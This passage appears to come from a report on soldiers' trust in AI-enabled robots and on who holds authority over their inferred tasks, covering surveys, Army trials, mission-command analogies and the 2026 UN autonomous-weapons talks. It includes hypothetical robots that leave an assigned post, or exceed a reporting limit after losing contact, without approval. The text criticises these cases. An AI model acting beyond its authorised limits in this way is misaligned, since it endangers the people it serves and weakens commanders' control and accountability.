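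The comparison has other weak points. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The statistical adjustment should account for some of these differences, but it can't show that military training caused the gap in trust. Participants may also have rejected correct advice because they were confident in their own answers, not because they distrusted AI. Finally, the cadets did the task at a keyboard, where they risked nothing by being wrong.

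Proficiency can encourage overtrust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera as finding that people made significantly more errors from overtrust when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one. As a machine improves, a squad has more need of another reason to stay alert, such as occasional drills in which the robot is set to make mistakes.

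### What officers and experts want from a machine

Surveys can ask about situations that no trial could safely create. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about a hypothetical war against an equally strong enemy, in which the Army uses a new AI-enabled technology. The survey, described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), was a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine versions of the scenario, in which nine features of the technology varied at random, and rated their trust in each version from 1 to 5. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate the average effect of each one on trust. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers.

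On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main effects were:

| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths, instead of two at most | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 to +0.10 |
| Full autonomy, instead of a mix of human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence gathering, instead of strikes | +0.07 |
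| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.04 to +0.05 |

One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so only civilian deaths changed the officers' answers by more than one step. Precision, the feature closest to proficiency, mattered about a third as much as civilian deaths. Trust did not depend on whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia was also using it. Full autonomy lowered trust, particularly for strikes. Roff and Danks had argued that more autonomy gives soldiers less reason for trust, and these officers' stated trust was at least consistent with that.

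Civilian deaths may have had a large effect because officers took them as a sign that the system performs badly. Officers may instead have been condemning the operation, since a weapon can be perfectly predictable and still kill people whom its users have a duty to protect. A single rating of "trust" can't separate these explanations. Either way, the officers were judging more than whether the machine would do its task as expected, which fits the theories that add purpose or integrity to ability.

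The survey measured only stated trust, from officers at desks who would be responsible for introducing such systems but would probably not walk beside one. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, a commentary with the same title as Roff and Danks's article, says the officers were a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may authorise such systems without trusting them, and called this a serious problem.

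In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. These younger respondents trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. Their answers may be compatible with the caution of the West Point cadets. The West Point experiment recorded what cadets did with wrong advice, while the survey asked how they felt about a described machine, and people who accept an inaccurate system in principle may still check its answers in practice.

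Experts who think about training put more weight on predictability. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 colleagues at the research company Sonalysts, all with military backgrounds and experience of command and control. The aim was to design a simulated environment for research on teams of people and AI. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an autonomous teammate in it must be able to do certain things:

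| The autonomous teammate must be able to | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Notify teammates of progress and changes of state | 4.67 |
| Accept guidance as conditions and priorities change | 4.50 |
| Acknowledge what teammates tell it | 4.25 |
| Watch for conditions in which it is likely to fail, and warn teammates not to rely on it | 4.25 |
| Keep to a chain of command | 4.25 |
| Monitor and report its own status accurately | 4.25 |

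Most of these would help teammates foresee or redirect what the machine does. In their own words, respondents gave reasons for trust that included a good track record, an understanding of the machine's logic, and a signal when a problem is beyond its limits. Surprising or erratic actions would damage their trust. They disagreed most over whether people and machines should be able to swap roles.

These opinions come from a dozen people at one company who had little or no experience with autonomous teammates and were thinking about headquarters, not rifle squads. The six things they listed are reasonable to test, but a machine that did all of them might still not win soldiers' trust. In Hoffman and Breazeal's cart-building experiment, people preferred the anticipatory robot but did not trust it more.

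### Recent exercises and wars

The most direct recent evidence from soldiers comes from a US programme on weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the task of measuring trust in AI-enabled arms. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how it collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events:

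| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone and watched live drops |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them against opposing troops for three weeks |
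| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission planning in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18) or fired a four-legged robot's weapon (6) |

The laboratory wanted a questionnaire that suited combat better than existing ones, which researchers had developed mostly with civilians or inexperienced personnel. Its questions compared the machine with a "battle buddy" on points such as whether it would keep a soldier concealed, provide proper covering fire and avoid killing its own side.

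A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, found four groups. The first was about whether the device followed the plan and worked properly, the second about whether it was dangerous or negligent, and the third about how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it contained positive questions about trust that ran in the wrong direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The events analyzed also had only 67 participants in total, which is few for a factor analysis. Still, the first two groups resemble proficiency and a fear of harm, which soldiers may not think of as opposite ends of one scale.

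At the live-fire event, the researchers assigned soldiers to drones with different levels of success to see whether trust would follow performance. The test ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers could adjust the sights and complete a round of practice. The 2025 paper does not report how trust changed, because the team was still analysing its data. It does record how the equipment performed when soldiers used it, which is more useful to a squad than a maker's account of what it can do. The laboratory belongs to the Army centre that develops such weapons, and a fully independent team could more easily publish disappointing results.

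In war, it is easier to find evidence that soldiers use a system than evidence that they trust it. Kahn and colleagues report that Ukrainian forces use software such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. They also cite reports that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, in the 2026 war against Iran. Both cases show that armed forces rely on these systems, but they don't show that individual soldiers trust them. An army can make a system part of its standard procedure, and soldiers under orders may have no alternative to using it.

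Heavy use of a system does not show that soldiers' trust in it is calibrated, since they may only be following procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation that wrote them is at fault. To distinguish calibrated trust from obedience, a unit would need to record when its soldiers override a system or switch off its autonomous mode, and whether they were right to do so.

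## How much initiative a machine may take, and who answers for it

A machine that infers its own micro-objectives is taking initiative, and somebody has to decide which of those tasks it may carry out without approval. A record of overrides shows when soldiers disagreed with the machine, but not whether it should have acted without asking them.

Suppose a squad is hiding in a wood above a road. The squad leader orders a robot to watch the road from beside a fallen trunk and report any vehicles. A bend hides 200 metres of the road, and the robot infers that it should move to where it can see that stretch. It drives 60 metres to the edge of the trees. An enemy drone spots it there and follows its tracks back to the squad, and mortar fire wounds two soldiers.

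The robot was watching the road better than before. More tests might have shown how often it picks a good viewpoint, but the leader would still have had reasons to make this decision themselves. The leader may know about the drone, or about a plan to withdraw along that side of the wood. Armies treat people much the same way. A private who is excellent at judging terrain can suggest a better position for the machine gun, but doesn't move it without telling anyone.

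The earlier rule on when to ask and when to act also leaves this question open, because it permits any action once the machine is sure enough. If shooting the wrong person is a loss of 2,000 units and asking a question is a loss of 2, an armed robot may fire without asking whenever it is more than 99.9% sure of its target. Anyone who thinks a person should make that decision, however sure the robot is, has to add a separate limit to the rule.

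### Commanding a machine through intent

Much of the debate over military autonomy has been about "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and colleagues define this as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. They argue that in war, continuous oversight needs a radio link that the enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful.

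They propose "meaningful human command" instead. A commander gives the machine an intent, some limits and instructions on when to report back, and the machine chooses its own actions within them. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who had in mind something more like a patient's advance instructions to doctors, with a person specifying beforehand what a weapon may do in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, and ask which of its principles a machine can meet. Their answers revise a 2020 assessment by Bunker:

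| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 | Reason for the 2026 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A machine can't trust people back, though a commander can gain confidence in it |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | It can hold a working model of the mission, the constraints and the intent |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent gives its planning software objectives and limits |
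| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders state the result and the constraints but leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | It can solve local problems that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can quantify risks and compare options |

The four upgraded answers rest on recent advances in AI, a review of the literature and a fictional story, not on a trial. In the story, a ground robot evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander chooses a partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the robot to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time. When the robot raises too much dust, it slows down on its own authority, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the robot sends a recommendation, but the message doesn't get through.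 It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working as it would between people, but the robot also exceeds its limit at this point. A human driver would probably have done the same, since the purpose of the mission was to save the soldier's life. But if losing contact gives a robot more freedom, the enemy can give it more freedom by jamming its radio. Because the detour ends well, nobody has to settle who is responsible for it. If the robot had hit a mine on the way, the commander would be answering for a route that the robot had orders to ask about first.

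Some of the answers in the table are also more limited than they seem. A robot can calculate that a route carries a 10% chance of detection, but the wounded soldier bears that risk, and in the story a human decides whether to accept it. As for shared understanding, language models in the household tests described earlier could plan a task almost perfectly and still miss dangers that any person would notice.

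Hepworth and colleagues think predicting each of a machine's actions may be impossible in some circumstances, but meaningful human command does not depend on it. Designers would instead build in constraints and preferences like those that shape the commander's own decisions. A squad that knows the constraints can plan around the robot. For example, one robot may choose its own trail but must always approach from the friendly side. This method fails when a constraint is missing, as with the road-watching robot, which had none about staying hidden.

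On this view, the squad leader authorised the move if it served the intent and stayed within the limits. The order named a position but didn't forbid leaving it. The leader could have foreseen the move only by knowing that the robot looks for better views, which is why Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to understand what a robot can do before giving it an intent. The leader remains accountable, but as part of a military unit whose existing rules, training and chain of command also contribute to control. Accountability therefore extends to the people who trained the squad and certified the robot, which could make it easier for any one of them to avoid blame.

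### Handling a machine like a trained dog

Roff and Danks suggested giving each autonomous weapon a handler whom the rest of the unit could trust. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) develops the idea into an account of responsibility. Soldiers already work with combat dogs, which are well trained and mostly reliable but sometimes act against their handlers' wishes. A handler can't see into the dog's mind but knows the dog well enough to often sense that it is about to misbehave, without being able to explain why.

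Wood prefers this analogy to two others. Some writers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which brings in other moral problems and suggests far too much unpredictability. Others have compared people working with AI to centaurs. But a centaur is a single creature, and the comparison hides that the machine can do things its human partner never intended.

The analogy holds only if the handler is involved early. Wood wants handlers to join while the AI is still in training, learn what data it uses, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, an officer orders the handler to do a task with the system, and the handler must judge whether using it there would be lawful and hold it back if not. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining. In return, the handler answers for what the system does, just as a dog handler answers for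 what a dog does once its muzzle is off.

This gives the clearest answer in the case of the road-watching robot. The handler authorised the move by letting the robot work unsupervised, and should have foreseen it after seeing the robot edge towards better views in training, so the handler is responsible for the result. But holding the handler responsible is fair only if the handler had that training. A rifleman who received the robot last week, or whose robot got new software overnight, would be just as responsible without knowing enough to foresee what it would do.

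Machines also differ from dogs in ways that Wood acknowledges. Networked machines can all make the same mistake at once, which dogs don't do. A dog may misjudge a situation because it is frightened, and a handler can learn to notice fear. A machine may fail because of a programming error, jamming or training data that an enemy has corrupted, and may show no outward sign beforehand. A handler could therefore be confident about a machine and wrong. The forecast test described earlier would show whether the handler's instincts are reliable.

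Soldiers can also grow attached to a familiar machine. Wood cites a 2009 news story about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Such a rescue defeats the purpose of sending a robot. Wood suggests teaming soldiers with a particular AI program and loading it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that they can abandon the vehicle without losing the partner they know.

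### Tool or teammate

Wood holds that AI systems are not agents and that a machine only executes processes and never acts. Wood still argues that handlers should *view* these systems as collaborators, because someone who thinks of an unpredictable machine as a simple tool like a hammer will be careless with it. Hepworth and colleagues would even give each robot the equivalent of a rank, to show what it is suited to and where it fits in the flow of information.

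The opposing position is that AI is not a team member in the human sense and that soldiers should not treat it as one. A robot makes no promises and loses nothing if the squad dies. Calling it a teammate encourages soldiers to credit it with loyalty or common sense. Hepworth and colleagues themselves give the example of a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk of its training makes it favour the most familiar beacon. The soldiers conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant. Soldiers who believe this may expect the vehicle to stay with the sergeant in an emergency, even if the sergeant's beacon is broken.

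If the robot is a tool, it did not authorise its own move away from the trunk. Developers gave it a function for changing position, testers passed it, somebody in the unit enabled it, and the squad leader used the robot without restricting it. Each of them answers for what they knew and could have changed.

| | Who authorised the move? | Who could have foreseen it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
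| Meaningful human command | The squad leader, if it fitted the intent and limits | The leader, if familiar with what the robot can do | The leader, within the unit's chain of command |
| Handler | The handler, by letting it work unsupervised | The handler, from training with it | The handler |
| Tool | Whoever enabled the function and used it | Developers and testers, and the leader if they passed on what they knew | Each person, for their own part |

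The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because nobody in it thinks the robot should be held responsible. While the robot is moving, soldiers are safer if they treat it as something that may act on its own. After an accident, investigators should treat it as equipment and look for the people whose decisions led to the robot's movement. Calling the robot a "teammate" does harm when the idea carries over into the investigation.

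Soldiers may care more about who is in charge than about the label. Lushenko and Sparrow, whom Hepworth and colleagues cite, found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy with machines directed by humans than with machines that gave the directions.

### Sorting inferred tasks by authority

Whichever view a squad takes, its leader has to decide before a mission what the robot may do alone. One way is to sort the tasks it might infer into three classes:

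| Class | What belongs here | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infer and do | Tasks that are easy to undo, stay within the leader's limits and put nobody else at risk | Steering round a fallen tree, halting when the squad halts, stowing batteries away from water |
| Infer and propose | Tasks that depart from the order or could expose or obstruct other people | Moving to a new observation position, following 2nd Squad uphill, breaking off to fetch a casualty |
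| Do only when ordered | Tasks that could kill someone, or that cross a boundary set for people's safety | Firing a weapon, entering a field of fire, leaving the permitted area |

A task that fits two classes belongs in the stricter one. People also have to define the classes by things the robot can measure. If the robot judged whether a move was risky, it would have put the move to the edge of the trees in the first class, because it didn't recognise the danger. A better rule would let it move up to 5 metres from the trunk without asking. The limit has to apply to its distance from the trunk, not from its latest position, or twelve permitted moves would take it the full 60 metres.

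Under this rule, the robot would have reported that it could see another 200 metres of road from the edge of the trees and asked whether to move there. A leader who knew about the drone could have refused, even if the robot's proposal left out the danger. Responsibility would also have been easier to trace, because either the leader had authorised the move or the robot had moved without asking. In the second case, the investigation would start with the people who built and tested the limit.

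The scheme also takes less of the leader's attention than approving every task would. Suppose the robot infers 40 tasks an hour and each approval takes the leader 10 seconds. Approving all of them would take 400 seconds, or 11% of the hour. If only nine need a proposal, approval takes 90 seconds, or 2.5%. Soldiers can also predict the robot somewhat better, because they know what it won't do without an order even when they can't guess what it will do next.

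One objection is that a leader who has approved thirty sensible proposals may approve the next one without reading it, so the approval only creates the appearance of human judgement. Waiting for approval can also do harm, for instance if a casualty is bleeding while the robot asks whether to break off. And a task's class can change with the situation. Moving under cover after unloading is usually harmless, but not if a soldier is asleep in the bushes.

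Lost contact is harder, because jamming would stop the robot from acting if it treated silence as refusal, and would let it act without approval if it treated silence as consent. The leader could decide in advance what the robot may do without contact on each task. A robot carrying a casualty might be allowed to take a longer detour, for example, while one watching a road would stay put. For tasks in the strictest class, losing contact should never give the robot more authority.

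Classes could also change with experience, much as commanders give more freedom to subordinates who have proved themselves. If leaders approve 59 proposals of one kind in a row, they can be 95% confident that they would reject fewer than about 5% of such proposals, provided that they read each proposal, the cases are independent, and conditions stay similar. They might then let the robot do that task without asking.

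The use of force should stay in the strictest class however good the machine's record is. Nobody can undo a death, and an enemy can deliberately create conditions that the record doesn't include. The best argument against this rule is that human approval can be too slow. If six drones approach at 20 metres per second from 300 metres away, the squad has 15 seconds. A person who needs 5 seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at only three of them.

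An order given in advance would answer part of this objection. The leader could authorise the robot to shoot at drones, but not at people or vehicles, within 300 metres of the squad for the next hour. A person would still decide on the use of force, but before knowing exactly what the robot would shoot at. The broader the order, the more the decision depends on the robot's ability to tell an enemy drone from the squad's own.

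### What US policy requires on human judgement

US policy leaves room for such advance orders. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, as quoted by Wood, requires that people be able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Personnel must also remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI, and must have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 may have changed this wording.

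The directive requires human judgement but not human control over each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets conditions for such weapons instead of banning them. A commander can therefore exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask for further input.

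How much judgement is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers everything from missile defence to small drones, but it gives a squad leader little guidance. The directive does not require a person to approve every target. An advance order to shoot at drones could satisfy the directive if the leader understood how well the robot identifies drones.

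### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) negotiated elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December, contained several provisions that bear on a machine's initiative:

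- States may not use a weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires.
- They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.
- They should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People and states stay responsible for their decisions, because they can't transfer responsibility to machines.

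The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. If the road-watching robot had been armed, its move to the edge of the trees might count as ordinary navigation or as a new mission with different possible targets. The same draft covered any weapon system able to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September 2026 that coverage depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The draft would therefore cover an armed robot with that ability even on a mission to watch a road, but not an unarmed one.

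The negotiations also covered predictability. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), supported a paragraph in the summer's draft that would have required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and linked it to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. By this reasoning, a weapon whose effects its users can't foresee is a legal problem as well as a practical one for the soldiers beside it.

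The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. A week later its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it at a meeting to prepare for the treaty's review conference. In the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the agreed elements include human judgement and control, a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and measures on responsibility. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December draft is therefore only a rough guide to the final wording.

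States also interpret the adopted text differently. Before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood the text not to require constant direct human control, and to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within mission parameters that a person has already authorised (United Nations transcript, 4 September). On that reading, an armed robot could choose a better position on its own if a person had authorised it to move within that area.

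The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript. Britain and China called for a new mandate that others could accept.

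When the conference met in November, diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They agreed to more talks but left open whether any future measures would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. For now, each state decides how much initiative to give its armed machines, within the existing law of war.
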